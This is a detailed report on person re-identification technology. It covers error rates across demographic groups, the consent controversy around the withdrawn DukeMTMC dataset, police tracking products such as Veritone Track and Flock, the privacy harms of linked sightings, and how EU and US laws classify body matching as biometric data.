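At a shared threshold of 0.50, two strangers from group B are 4.6 times as likely to be falsely matched as two from group A. If the police are looking for one person from each group and 5,000 people from each pass the camera, about 7 people from A and 31 from B will be falsely matched to the wanted person from their own group. The groups' average scores differ by only 0.05, but false matches come from the upper tail of the scores, where a small shift greatly changes the share above the threshold.

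Raising the shared threshold to 0.55 gives group B the rate that group A had before. It also more than doubles the misses, and the ratio between the groups grows from 4.6 to nearly 6. Rathgeb and colleagues point out, however, that groups can have different average scores and still get the same decisions if nearly all the scores are far from the threshold.

### What the remedies cost

With separate thresholds of 0.50 for group A and 0.55 for group B, both groups have a false match rate of 0.13%, but the system now misses 15.9% of true matches in group B and 6.7% in group A. Rathgeb and colleagues describe the same conflict, in which equalizing one error rate can leave the other unequal. A miss is the worse error in a search for a lost child, while a false match is worse when it leads the police to stop someone. To choose a threshold, the system would also have to assign every passer-by to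 a group, which means classifying people by sex or race from surveillance images and sometimes getting it wrong.

**Balancing the training data** addresses a likely cause directly, but Rathgeb and colleagues report conflicting evidence on faces. Some researchers traced unfairness to unbalanced training data, and others found that balanced data were not enough. Balancing a data set also requires knowing everyone's demographic group, which means collecting more sensitive information about the people filmed. The GREW team suggests drawing a balanced sample from a large set, but that can discard most of it. If the smallest of four groups makes up 5% of 10,000 people, a balanced sample has only 2,000 people, 500 from each group. Synthetic people would avoid some of these problems, but Rathgeb and colleagues warn that some generators reproduce people from their own training data, and that it is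 uncertain how well synthetic data represent real use.

*FairCLIP* adds a term to the loss that penalises a model when one group's similarity scores are distributed differently from those of all groups combined. The gap between racial groups in how often the model predicted glaucoma fell from 15.4 to 6.1 points with a smaller image encoder, but grew from 10.1 to 17.8 points with a larger one. These results varied widely between training runs and concern eye scans, so they are weak evidence of how well the method would work for re-ID. An operator would still have to test the finished model, because adding the term does not guarantee a smaller gap.

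Researchers can train an encoder so that a second network fails to predict gender or BMI from its embeddings. This mainly limits what an outsider could infer, and it may increase matching errors. If an encoder never confuses men with women, a man's picture can match falsely only with the men in a gallery. If half the gallery is female and the encoder loses all trace of sex, the number of possible false matches could double. BMI is even harder to give up because build helps make a person recognisable. Pal and colleagues therefore recommend keeping such cues but preventing accuracy from depending too much on them.

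It may be possible to reduce how much embeddings reveal about these attributes without losing much accuracy. Of the three models in AttriBE, SemReID generally revealed the least about the four attributes, yet it had the highest Rank-1 accuracy on BRIAR (34.8%, compared with 32.9% for PFD and 28.0% for DC-Former). The models differ in many other ways, so this doesn't show that removing attributes preserves accuracy. An operator who relied on removal would also need to test stronger classifiers on embeddings of people neither network had seen in training, since an attribute that one small network can't detect may still be there.

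## Where the training images come from and who consented

To train and test a re-ID model, researchers need several pictures of each person from different cameras. The cheapest way to get them is to film a place where people already walk, often a university campus.

| Collection | People | Images | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market-1501 | 1,501 | 32,668 | Six cameras at Tsinghua University |
| DukeMTMC | About 2,000 | Over 2 million video frames | Eight cameras at Duke University |
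| MSMT17 | 4,101 | 126,441 | 15 cameras on a campus |
| RGBNT201 | 201 | 4,787 sets of three | Four places on a campus |
| LUPerson | Over 200,000 | About 4 million | Street videos from the web |

Balasubramanian names Tsinghua as the source of Market-1501, and *A Culturally-Aware Benchmark for Person Re-Identification in Modest Attire* (2024) gives a university campus as the source of MSMT17. It is much harder to establish what the people in these pictures knew. Balasubramanian's descriptions of Market-1501 and MSMT17, and Qi and colleagues' description of RGBNT201, include the numbers of people and images but don't mention notice, consent or terms of release. The original collectors may still have put up signs or had permission to film.

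Asking for consent was never practical for LUPerson. Someone filming a street for a travel video had no reason to warn passers-by about re-ID, and the researchers who later cropped those people out of the footage had no names or addresses for them. People who don't know they are in the dataset also can't ask to be removed.

### Filming at Duke University

DukeMTMC has the best-documented history of the five. On one day in March 2014, eight cameras on Duke's campus in North Carolina each recorded 85 minutes of video, when the researchers knew students would be walking between classes. The Duke Chronicle's *A Duke study recorded thousands of students' faces* (2019) reports that the US Army Research Office and the National Science Foundation paid for the study. The team published the data in 2016. According to Adam Harvey's *Duke MTMC Dataset* (2021), the cameras also filmed students entering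 the university chapel. The number of people recorded is uncertain. The original paper mentions 2,700, the annotation file lists 1,812, and the researchers usually wrote 2,000.

Carlo Tomasi, the professor in charge, described the notice in *Video analysis research at Duke*, a 2019 letter to the student newspaper, The Duke Chronicle. Posters at every entrance to the area explained the research and gave an email address and phone number for anyone who wanted their data erased, but nobody asked for this. Notice with a chance to opt out is weaker than consent, because a student who hurried past without reading the poster stayed in the data. Even someone who read it could not have known who would later use the footage.

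Duke's Institutional Review Board, the committee that reviews studies involving people, had approved filming in a "defined indoor space", with the data available only to researchers who asked for it. The team instead filmed outdoors and put the data on a public website. After press reports prompted an investigation, the university found a "significant deviation from the approved protocol" and took the website down on 25 April 2019. (*Data and its (dis)contents*, a 2020 survey of how researchers build and use data sets, gives the date as 2 June.) Tomasi apologised to everyone in the recordings and wrote that the board was not to blame, because he had failed to consult it.

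Duke University acknowledged a breach of research rules but did not concede that filming people outdoors was unlawful. Its spokesman told The Duke Chronicle that outdoor campus areas are public spaces where anyone may be photographed (*You asked about the Duke data set study*, 2019).

### Who used the footage

Harvey and his colleague Jules LaPlace traced the research papers that used DukeMTMC. They verified 143 citations from China, 47.8% of the world total, and 57 from the United States. The Chinese users included two military academies and the companies Megvii, SenseTime, Hikvision and CloudWalk. The New York Times, as cited by The Duke Chronicle, listed all four companies among those that had supplied Chinese police with face recognition software. Harvey also lists papers with links to Microsoft, IBM, IARPA and the US Department of Homeland Security.

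Tomasi wrote that his group studied motion in video and had no interest in identifying anyone. A 2017 follow-up paper by the data set's creators, however, named surveillance and security among the applications of tracking groups of people. Other researchers later used some of the pictures in QMUL-SurvFace, a collection for recognising low-resolution faces. A person who accepted the posters' description of the research would not have expected this use.

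The DukeMTMC licence offered little protection. *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) reports that the licence banned commercial use, but points out that government use isn't commercial and can raise equal or greater concerns. The paper reports no clear evidence that DukeMTMC was used commercially. Citations show that surveillance companies published experiments on the footage, but this is weaker evidence of commercial use than finding a model trained on it in a product.

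### Research on a withdrawn data set

Copies of the Duke data remained available after the website closed. The most popular is DukeMTMC-reID, a set of cropped pictures that its makers could produce automatically from the original annotations. In a blog post, *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, Peng and colleagues counted at least 135 papers that used Duke data after the takedown, 116 of them through derived sets. In a later study, they sampled a fifth of the citing papers and found 73 uses in 2020 alone, which would mean about 365 in total that year if the sample was representative.

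Peng and colleagues partly blame the way the withdrawal happened. Tomasi's apology appeared in a student newspaper, and the project's web address stopped working. Nobody officially told researchers to stop using the data. Some may therefore not have known about the problem in 2021, when He and colleagues tested TransReID on DukeMTMC-reID and on Occluded-Duke, a derived set of images of partly hidden people.

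Ignorance is a less plausible explanation now. At least nine papers from July 2025 to November 2026 still report tests on Duke data, and several show that their authors knew its status:

- In *Occlusion-Guided Feature Purification Learning via Reinforced Knowledge Distillation for Occluded Person Re-Identification* (2025), the researchers note that the creators abandoned the data over privacy. They promise not to release code or trained models for it, but test on three Duke sets anyway.
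- The researchers behind *From Calibration to Refinement* (2026) write that the set "is not public", and those behind *AIDA-ReID* (2026) that they use it "strictly for academic research".
- For *What really matters for person re-identification?* (2025), a study of which attributes models rely on, the reason was practical. Only Market-1501 and DukeMTMC had usable attribute labels.

Other papers describe the set without mentioning the withdrawal. They include *DPM++* (2026), *A Generative AI Integrated Multimodal Framework for Low-Latency Multi-Camera Person Re-Identification* (2026) and *Intra-Class Diversity Loss for Person Re-Identification* (November 2026).

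Researchers keep using the data so that they can compare their methods with earlier work. *Intra-Class Diversity Loss* compares its method with eleven published ones on DukeMTMC-reID, and a paper without those results would look incomplete next to competing papers. *A review of Recent Techniques for Person Re-Identification* (2025) acknowledges that Duke retracted the dataset, but still uses it and Market-1501 for its own comparison because most of the work it reviews uses both.

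The same could happen with MSMT17. *A Dual-stage Prompt-driven Privacy-preserving Paradigm for Person Re-Identification* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites it alongside DukeMTMC-reID as a dataset withdrawn over privacy, but gives no date or details. MSMT17 remains the main test for the newest models.

### What informed consent covers

BRIAR, the US intelligence programme on long-range recognition, asked its subjects for consent before filming them. Pal and colleagues state that everyone in the pictures gave informed consent to take part, including to the use of their images in publications. Their sample of 2,077 volunteers includes more people than Market-1501, which shows that a large dataset can be collected with consent. This approach costs more because researchers have to recruit people and film them repeatedly. Volunteers who know about the cameras may also walk less naturally than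 passers-by.

*An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation* (2020) points out that consent to appear in a data set is not consent to every later use of it. A volunteer might be happy to help researchers study how people walk but object to a border agency using the result. BRIAR's published aims include border security and counterterrorism, so its volunteers could at least have learned what the technology was for. How much their consent covers depends on whether the form named such uses and whether it allowed other organisations to reuse the data.

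Withdrawing consent is also difficult. An operator can delete a volunteer's pictures, but a model already trained on them stays the same unless somebody retrains it. Consent may also cover only the last stage of training. FarSight's body-shape encoder learned from CLIP, and nobody could have asked everyone pictured in CLIP's 400 million training images. A volunteer's consent doesn't cover the strangers whose images the finished system will later search.

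Some newer collections fall between BRIAR and Duke on consent. *Multi-modal Multi-platform Person Re-Identification* (2025) describes a dataset of 1,930 people filmed from the ground and from drones. The researchers obtained permits, posted public notices, obscured the faces and deleted the raw footage. Users of the data must sign an agreement that prohibits commercial use, which creates a record of who has it, but passers-by were given only the public notices.

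*ENTIRe-ID* (2024), a set of 4.45 million images of 13,540 people, blurs faces to protect privacy, because most of the original pictures clearly revealed who the people were. But blurring faces does little to prevent re-identification, since a re-ID model can still compare clothes and build.

### Review boards, conference rules and impact statements

The Duke case shows the value and the limits of a review board. The board had set sensible conditions, but it discovered the breach only five years after the filming, when journalists asked. A board also has little control over the many researchers elsewhere who download a finished data set and never film anyone.

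Conferences can influence those researchers because they decide which papers to publish. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, tells authors not to use data sets that their creators have withdrawn, except to audit them. Peng and colleagues found that two other prestigious conferences, CVPR and AAAI, had published papers that used Duke data after the takedown. They proposed that authors should have to list and justify every data set they use, and that journals should reject papers based on withdrawn ones.

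Some conferences, including ICML, also require an impact statement. Qi and colleagues write in the statement for their ICML paper, FUSE, that their work has many potential consequences for society, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". The wording closely follows a stock sentence that ICML offers for work whose effects are already well established, so readers can infer little from it about what the researchers thought. A paper on tracking people can therefore meet the requirement without mentioning surveillance in its impact statement, even though FUSE names "intelligent surveillance" as an application in its introduction.

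Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues (2025), in *Computer-Vision Research Powers Surveillance Technology*, examined computer vision papers and the patents that cite them. They found that most of these documents concern human bodies or body parts, and that the number of papers linked to surveillance patents grew fivefold between the 1990s and the 2010s. They also found that researchers often avoid mentioning people by writing about "objects". In re-ID, for example, He and colleagues and Qi and colleagues both call their task "object re-identification", a term that covers cars as well as pedestrians.

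Patent citations are indirect evidence, because companies patent many things they never sell and a patent may cite a paper only as background. Even so, the citations make it hard to argue that surveillance is a remote or accidental use of this research.

### Training on people who don't exist

Synthetic people could in principle remove the need to film anyone. For early synthetic collections, designers had to model characters, clothes and scenes in game engines. Li and colleagues replaced most of that work with an image generator, Stable Diffusion, to make GenePerson, a set of 130,519 pictures of 6,641 invented people. ChatGPT supplied lists of clothes, hairstyles, body shapes and skin colours, which software combined into descriptions. Stable Diffusion generated each person in up to 42 poses on one canvas, so every picture came with the right identity label. Software then cut out the figures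 and placed them in generated streets and parks.

They tested models on real pictures from Market-1501 without any training on that set:

| Training images | Rank-1 | mAP |
|---|---|---|
| DukeMTMC-reID (real people) | 49.8 | 22.5 |
| PersonX (game engine) | 44.0 | 20.4 |
| RandPerson (game engine) | 55.6 | 28.8 |
| GenePerson | 57.0 | 31.9 |
| GenePerson, with their training method | 57.7 | 32.6 |

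Li and colleagues' conclusion that synthetic people train a better model than real ones holds only against the small real sets they chose. On the same test, DiffReID and MUVA reached a Rank-1 of about 83% after training on MSMT17 and about 95% after training on Market-1501 itself. Replacing real people with GenePerson therefore seems to lower Rank-1 by about 25 points compared with training on a large set from unfamiliar cameras, and by nearly 40 compared with training on pictures from the same cameras. These gaps are approximate because the training methods differ. GenePerson's lead over the other synthetic sets is also uncertain, because Li and colleagues don't state whether those results came from the same kind of network.

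Mixing real and synthetic pictures can recover some accuracy. According to *Domain Generalization for Person Re-identification*, some researchers train on synthetic people first and then fine-tune on a limited number of real ones. In *Reinforcement-Guided Synthetic Data Generation for Privacy-Sensitive Identity Recognition*, Jia, Du and colleagues (2026) fine-tune a generator on real pictures and reward it for new ones that preserve each person's identity while adding variety. The re-ID model then trains on real and generated pictures together. This makes a small collection of real pictures more useful, but someone still has to film and label the people in it.

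Synthetic data do not fully remove the consent problem either. Stable Diffusion was trained on pictures of real people, so using it shifts the question of consent from the re-ID data to the generator's training data. In ClonedPerson, another synthetic dataset, every figure corresponds to a real individual. Researchers also still need images of real people to test whether a model works. Li and colleagues cite the withdrawal of DukeMTMC-reID as a reason to use synthetic data, but it is also one of the two datasets they test on.

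### The case for public benchmarks

Researchers have good reason to want real pictures that others can obtain. If only companies and police forces held such data, outsiders would have to take their accuracy claims on trust. A shared test lets anyone compare models, repeat an experiment or look for bias. The problems with CityGuard's fairness results came to light because other researchers had published which labels its pedestrian data contained. Withdrawing a data set can also hinder scrutiny. Peng and colleagues cite the critics Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen, who argue that people need to be able to study data sets that have shaped systems in everyday use, even after their creators remove them.

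This argument supports giving access to people who want to check a model. It does not require a public download link, and it only weakly supports using withdrawn pictures to show that a new model scores a point higher. Duke's review board had approved sharing the footage only with researchers who requested it, so the university would have known whom to contact when it withdrew the data. Instead, its spokesman told the student newspaper that Duke had "no way of knowing" how people had used the data.

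## How police and businesses track people without using faces

Re-ID research has reached police investigators in at least one well-documented case. In 2007 Sean Gong, a professor at Queen Mary University of London, founded a spin-off called Vision Semantics to develop systems that follow people and vehicles through public places. The university reports that the American software company Veritone acquired the firm's video technology in the third quarter of 2022. Veritone used it in Tracker, a product it released at the end of that year and now sells as Track.

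### From one selected figure to a timeline

The process Veritone described at the launch is ordinary re-ID in different terms. The gallery is the stored detections, which Veritone calls "human-like objects", and the query is a figure that an investigator selects in one of the videos. The investigator then reviews the best matches.

Track also offers attribute search, which starts from a description instead of a picture. Veritone demonstrated this for MIT Technology Review's *How a new type of AI is helping police* (2025), using footage from subway stations and the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Users could search by body size, gender, hair colour and style, clothing, shoes and accessories. The software assembled a timeline of one person across places and cameras. Police can add video from body cameras, drones and YouTube, and clips that residents send in from phones and doorbell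 cameras.

In May 2025 Track had 400 customers, including state and local police departments and universities. MIT Technology Review didn't report how many were police forces or how often they used it. US attorneys at the Department of Justice began using Track in criminal investigations in August 2024. The Departments of Defense and Homeland Security used other Veritone software, which includes face recognition, but the company would not say which federal agencies used Track.

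Police often know the name of the person they are following. Jon Gacek, who runs Veritone's public-sector business, said in StateScoop's *New vehicle and people tracking software doesn't need biometrics or license plates* that customers "generally know who they are and you're just trying to find them". Track may never produce a name, but when police already have one, every sighting it finds goes into that person's file.

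### The claim that Track uses no biometric data

On its product page, *A better way to track persons and vehicles of interest*, Veritone promises tracking "without using biometric data" or personally identifiable information. Queen Mary University of London makes a broader claim, that re-ID works without facial features "or any other physical characteristics". That is wrong for Track, which lets users search by body size and hair. Gacek also named height among the attributes Track relies on.

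Track's algorithm also uses skin tone to tell people apart, a Veritone spokesperson told MIT Technology Review, although users can't enter a skin colour as a search term. The Marshall Project's *How AI-Powered Police Forces Watch Your Every Move* mentions that Track can't be used to track people by skin colour, but not that the algorithm uses skin tone. When an investigator selects a dark-skinned man in one video, Track searches for people who resemble him, partly by skin tone.

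Critics object that Track gets round the limits many places have put on face recognition. Montana and Maine sharply restrict its use by police, and San Francisco and Oakland ban it almost completely. Veritone's chief executive, Ryan Steelberg, largely confirms that Track was meant to get round such limits. He said the idea behind it was to ask how the company could still help to identify criminals "if we're not allowed to track people's faces". Nobody has established whether police in a city with a ban are using Track. Steelberg said that several court cases included evidence from Track but would not name them.

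The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) called Track the first non-biometric tracking system it had seen in use at scale in the US. Nathan Wessler, one of its lawyers, argues that clothing can be almost as good as a face for following someone, because many people wear the same coat, boots and backpack all winter. A clothing match can therefore stay useful for more than a day. Gacek responds that Track is a "culling tool" for finding the important parts of a video and is not meant for general surveillance. Most customers may use it that way today, but the search method isn't limited to people suspected of a crime.

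### Track in 2026

In May 2025 Steelberg said the company was less than a year from running Track on live video. In July 2026, Intel's *AI-Driven Video Analysis for Investigative Workflows* (2026), a sales brief for Track, still described it as a tool for recorded video. The brief adds that Track "does not perform automated identification or enforcement". Neither the brief nor Veritone's product page gives an error rate.

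Veritone cut costs in the second quarter and said it was expanding its presence in the public sector (Veritone, 2026), but *Veritone Q2 Earnings Call Highlights* (Griffin, 2026) reported pressure on its public-sector revenue. In September 2026 Veritone announced that it was one of twelve approved suppliers on a British framework for digital forensic software, worth up to £960 million over eight years. The framework makes it easier for public bodies to buy from the listed companies, but Veritone's place on it doesn't show that any British police force has bought Track.

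### Searches for people on foot in Flock's network

Flock Safety, an American company best known for number plate readers, has more than 120,000 cameras across the US. Its FreeForm tool lets police type a description and search footage for matches. 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars* found at least hundreds of searches for people, including "person on skateboard" and "heavy-set male with a black and white hat". Some searches covered many hundreds of cameras at once, and some mentioned race or signs of political affiliation.

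Far fewer than the total of 120,000 cameras can do this. According to TechRadar's *Flock's AI search tool for police officers has been reverse engineered*, free-form search for people needs a full video camera, and much of the network consists of plate readers. TechRadar also reports that the software blocks search terms related to race, ethnicity and religion. The searches that 404 Media found may predate the block, or the block may be easy to get around.

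Police have used the network for minor matters. For *Cops Are Using Flock to Spy on People*, Biddle (2026) obtained search records from Plano, a small town in Illinois. They contained more than 1,200 searches in the category "Curfew/Loitering/Vagrancy Violations", from police across Illinois and as far away as Georgia. Many were for a particular vehicle, and others were for people on foot. One search, by police in Norcross, Georgia, covered 6,098 camera networks. Since the records include only searches that reached Plano's cameras, the national total must be higher.

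These reports confirm only attribute search, in which each query returns people who fit a description. An officer who wants to follow one of them has to recognise the same person in the results. Flock Safety's *How AI Video Search Helps Healthcare Security* states that FreeForm uses no face recognition and "is not designed to identify a specific person". The company also says its systems cannot track people over time, which BGR's *Flock Cameras Are Tracking More Than License Plates* questions.

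Two newer functions make that claim harder to defend. The first is an "AI-powered watch list". Police mark out part of a city, and video cameras scan it continuously until someone fits a description such as "person wearing scrubs". In a hospital district, that example would flag a large share of the workforce. The second is OS Investigate, which Flock says it is still testing. According to The Next Web's *Flock built an AI tool that lets police search for people*, police can use it to find people and vehicles by their pattern of movement, without a name, a plate or a reported crime. The article's description of the tool points mainly to driving patterns, so it isn't evidence that Flock re-identifies pedestrians.

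### Other systems that reports group with re-ID

News reports often discuss these tools together with others that work quite differently. In New Orleans, a non-profit called Project NOLA ran 200 cameras on private property and used face recognition to compare passers-by with a list of wanted people. Officers who had installed its app received an alert with the location whenever someone on the list appeared. The Marshall Project reports that the system contributed to dozens of arrests from 2023 onwards, although the city had limited police use of face recognition in 2022. Shortly before The Washington Post published an investigation in 2025, the police said they would suspend the alerts. The city's ordinance was a poor fit for Project NOLA because it was written for searches run by the police themselves. Track exposes a different gap, since it does not use faces and many other laws were written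 for searches that do.

New York's transport authority has discussed a third kind of system, which classifies behaviour. In April 2025 its security chief described software that could raise an alert if someone on the network was "acting out, irrational". Such an alert doesn't require matching the person to earlier footage.

Police have also used gait recognition, which matches the body, for years. The Associated Press reported in November 2018 that police in Beijing and Shanghai were using software from a Chinese company, Watrix. The company claimed the software could recognise people by their walk from up to 50 metres away. It could not yet analyse live video, and took about ten minutes to search an hour of footage.

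Private businesses' use of these tools is harder to document than police use. Flock markets video search to hospital security teams, and Veritone has offered Tracker to property and event managers as a way to follow people from camera to camera. These are sales pitches, so they show which customers the companies want, but not how many shops, hospitals or landlords have bought the tools.

### Benefits claimed, and the evidence for them

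Saving time is the most plausible benefit. Gacek told StateScoop about a university police chief with access to 3,000 cameras and no practical way to monitor them. Those cameras record 72,000 hours of video a day, and watching it all at normal speed would take 9,000 people an eight-hour shift each. Even a fairly inaccurate search could help an investigator decide where to start.

The companies' own figures are less convincing. In *The Challenges of Tracking Persons of Interest Across Video Files (Part 1)*, Veritone says its software can analyse a ten-minute video in minutes, compared with eight hours for a person. But a person can watch the video in ten minutes. The comparison holds only for someone who studies every frame, since eight hours allows 1.6 seconds for each of the 18,000 frames in a ten-minute video at 30 frames a second. A police employee quoted on the page *Flock FreeForm* describes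 narrowing 6,000 results down to three. Those results were cars, which differ in make and model and change appearance less often than people, who change their clothes.

Veritone also advertises Track for finding missing people within the first 48 hours and for rescuing trafficking victims. Both uses make sense, particularly if relatives have a recent photograph and know what the person was wearing, because most matches within a day or two don't involve a change of clothes. Queen Mary University of London says the technology helped solve a $32 million theft in the US and a murder in Australia, but gives no details that would show whether investigators could have solved the cases without it. A list of successes also leaves out searches that found nobody or led to the wrong person.

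A linked record could clear a suspect by showing that they were elsewhere at the time of a crime. Steelberg hopes that Track is "exonerating people as much as we're helping police find the bad guys", but named no case in which it had exonerated anyone. A defendant would need access to the tool, or at least to the footage, and police have more reason to search for sightings that support their theory than for ones that refute it.

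Supporters of Project NOLA credit it with a sharp drop in crime. Crime also fell in many other American cities in those years, so the drop alone is weak evidence that the cameras work. A better test of any of these tools would be to give them to some police units and not to others, then compare how many missing people each group found, how quickly it found them, and how many innocent people it investigated.

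### What linked sightings reveal

An ordinary camera records what happened in one place. Re-ID turns many such recordings into the history of one person. Suppose five cameras in a city record these invented sightings:

| Day | Time | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 09:02 | Entrance to a fertility clinic |
| Wednesday | 18:30 | Door of an apartment block |
| Friday | 13:05 | Street outside a mosque |
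| Saturday | 14:20 | Square during a demonstration |
| Saturday | 16:10 | Café, at a table with another demonstrator |

Separately, these are five clips among thousands that nobody has reason to watch. If a system links them to one woman, they suggest where she lives, what medical treatment she may be having, her religion, her politics and one of her friends. A card payment at the café would add her name to all five. She did none of this in secret, but a stranger who saw her at the clinic would not normally have seen her at the mosque as well. If the Friday sighting is actually of another woman in a similar coat, the record may give the first woman the wrong religion.

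Linked sightings can reveal relationships between people in a similar way. Suppose 10,000 commuters pass a station camera at random moments during a two-hour rush. On any one day, about 14 of them pass within five seconds of a given man, and one day's footage isn't enough to tell whether he knows them. The chance that a particular stranger passes that close to him is 10/7,200, or 0.14%, on any one day, and about three in a million on at least three of 20 working days. Among all 10,000 commuters, the expected number of strangers who do so at least three times is 0.03. A month of linked sightings would therefore make a travelling companion stand out. Real commuters don't arrive at random, though, and someone who catches the same train every morning would look like an associate too.

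Veritone openly offers this kind of analysis. Its product page advertises insight into a person's "activities and associations", and Intel's brief mentions timelines that reveal "movements, interactions, and contextual relationships".

Police databases can add to such a record. In a webinar described in 404 Media's *Flock Taught Cops How to Surveil No Kings Protesters*, a speaker imagined an officer who stops a driver and looks him up in Flock's Nova tool, which searches dispatch logs, police records and jail records together. The officer learns that the man has had contact with police over illegal street driving and has links to a car club. In the speaker's example, that contact and those links justify towing his car for 90 days instead of writing a citation.

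The same webinar covered the use of Flock's technology to watch "small parades" and the No Kings protests, a series of demonstrations against the Trump administration. According to Biometric Update's *Veritone Track updated to include AI assisted vehicle tracking at scale*, Veritone's product can also monitor large public gatherings. Neither report documents a case in which police used re-ID to list the people at a peaceful protest. Such monitoring is a concern because the footage remains searchable, so an agency that becomes interested in a march a month later can still try to work out where the marchers went.

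The best-documented abuses so far involve number plates, which are much easier to search than bodies. Police officers have used Flock to follow former partners. 404 Media's *Cops Keep Getting Arrested for Using Flock to Stalk People* quotes an affidavit in which an officer warned a colleague to stop looking up his ex-girlfriend's car. The ACLU says search records show that local police ran many plate searches for US immigration authorities. *U.S. Senators raise privacy alarms over nationwide AI camera network* (Figueroa, 2026) reports a woman's testimony at a September 2026 Senate hearing that she was wrongfully arrested over a fatal crash after a Flock camera had photographed her car three miles away. A searchable record of pedestrians could lead to the same harms, and people could not escape it by leaving their cars at home.

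Outsiders may also obtain such records. Biometric Update reports that a 550-gigabyte Veritone database was found exposed on the internet in May 2024, and that it included police body-camera footage and biometric images.

### Do people behave differently when someone may be watching?

Cameras are partly meant to change behaviour. In 2019, Piza, Welsh and colleagues reviewed 40 years of CCTV research and found that crime fell by about 13% in places with cameras, relative to comparable places without them. The effect was clearest in car parks. This suggests that some people respond to being watched, although part of the drop could come from arrests.

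Tracking may also discourage lawful behaviour, which lawyers call a chilling effect. Some of the best evidence comes from Jonathon Penney's 2016 study of traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism before and after June 2013, when the press revealed the extent of US internet surveillance. Views dropped sharply that month, and the earlier upward trend turned downward, even though reading the articles was legal. News coverage and other events may also have affected the numbers, but fear of being watched is a reasonable explanation for much of the change.

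It is uncertain how far this applies to street cameras. People are used to being visible in public, and many don't know that software can link sightings of them, so they have no reason to stay away. Those who do know may have more to fear than Wikipedia readers did. MIT Technology Review notes that US immigration officers have detained activists after they appeared at pro-Palestinian protests. A foreign student who reads about Track might reasonably decide to skip the next march, even if no agency ever searches the footage.

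People who avoid places because of tracking are hard to count, since cameras don't record them there. Researchers could compare attendance at clinics, places of worship and demonstrations before and after a city announces a tracking system, and use nearby cities without one as a control. They would also need to ask people why they stayed away, since bad weather or a dull list of speakers can also reduce attendance at a demonstration.

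## Whether the law treats body matching as biometric identification

Veritone's claim that Track uses no biometric data has legal consequences. If matching bodies counts as biometric identification, a shop in the EU will usually need explicit consent from everyone it films, and police will need official permission for many searches. Otherwise, much looser rules apply. The answer varies by jurisdiction because some laws define biometric data by purpose and others list particular body parts.

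### Data protection law in the EU

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law since 2018, applies to any information about a person who can be identified, directly or indirectly. Its preamble lists singling someone out as a means of identifying them. Article 4(14) defines biometric data more narrowly, as data that result from "specific technical processing" of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics and that allow or confirm that person's unique identification. Article 9 prohibits using biometric data to identify someone uniquely unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent.

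According to Mondaq, footage becomes biometric data only once somebody has technically processed it to help identify a person, so ordinary video is outside Article 9. Computing an embedding is clearly technical processing. The dispute over re-ID is about whether the embedding relates to the body, and whether linking two sightings amounts to unique identification.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, addressed linking in its guidelines on video devices, adopted in January 2020. Under the guidelines, Article 9 does not apply to a shop that only sorts visitors by age and gender, but it applies from the start if the shop stores templates to recognise visitors when they return or walk into another area. The Board's example is a system that follows people around a shop to show them tailored advertising on successive screens. Such a system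 re-identifies people without needing their names, although the Board was thinking of physical features and did not discuss clothes.

Police investigations come under a separate law, the Law Enforcement Directive. Its Article 10 allows police to use biometric data to identify someone only where strictly necessary. In the Board's guidelines on police face recognition, excerpted on Issuu, forms of identification include following a person's movements through public space and reconstructing a past journey to find out whom the person met.

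### The AI Act's rules on live and recorded video

The AI Act regulates AI systems as well as the data they use. Its definition of biometric data, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, is broader than the GDPR's because it doesn't require unique identification. Biometric identification means automatically recognising human features to establish a person's identity, by comparing that person's biometric data with data stored in a database. It is "remote" if the person plays no active part, typically because the camera is at a distance. Under the Act's preamble, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, the human features include body shape, gait and posture, and the definition of biometric identification applies whether or not the person has consented.

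The rules depend on who uses the system and whether the video is live or recorded. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists live remote biometric identification by police in publicly accessible places among the practices banned since February 2025. The ban has exceptions for finding missing people and victims of certain crimes, preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and locating suspects in listed serious crimes. "Live" includes short delays, so police can't avoid the ban by waiting a few minutes. Searches of recorded video and live use by private companies are legal but "high-risk", which brings duties such as human oversight.

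Those duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), dated 8 July, amended the Act to delay them. The amendment took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for biometric systems and lists missing technical standards as one reason for the delay. As of December 2026, the ban on live police use applies, but the high-risk rules for searching recordings do not.

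The clearest statement on body matching is in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published in May 2026. Under the draft, following "a person with a red scarf or a blue jacket" involves no biometric data. Tracking a fleeing suspect across cameras by clothing colour and body outline also involves none, provided the software does not extract or match biometric features. But comparing a fugitive's stored gait profile with station footage is biometric identification, and so is a search that combines face, height, frame, hair colour and gait to single out one person.

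Some of these examples are hard to reconcile. A body outline is a physical characteristic, and it is unclear how software could match one without extracting a feature of the body. The draft also states that using biometric samples to link criminal cases is not identification, but one of its later examples of identification is comparing a burglar's face with traces from other crime scenes to see whether the same person was involved.

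The European Commission's help page *Biometrics* repeats the outline example but doesn't resolve the difficulty. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

### American laws that list body parts

Illinois has one of the strictest biometric privacy laws in the United States, but it covers only a closed list of identifiers. Its definitions section, *740 ILCS 14/10*, lists retina or iris scans, fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of hand or face geometry. It excludes photographs and "physical descriptions such as height, weight, hair color, or eye color". Gait and body shape are not on the list. The law also applies only to private organisations, so it does not restrict a police department's own searches. *Public Act 103-0769*, in force since August 2024, amended the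 law to allow electronic signatures and to limit how much each person can recover, but did not change the list.

California's consumer privacy law has a broader definition of biometric information, which covers physiological and behavioural characteristics used, or intended to be used, to establish identity, and names gait patterns. JD Supra's *Is the CCPA’s definition of “biometric information” broader than the definition used* compares this definition with those of other states, including Illinois. But California's law mainly gives people rights to notice, deletion and limits on use, and doesn't generally require businesses to get consent before collecting the data.

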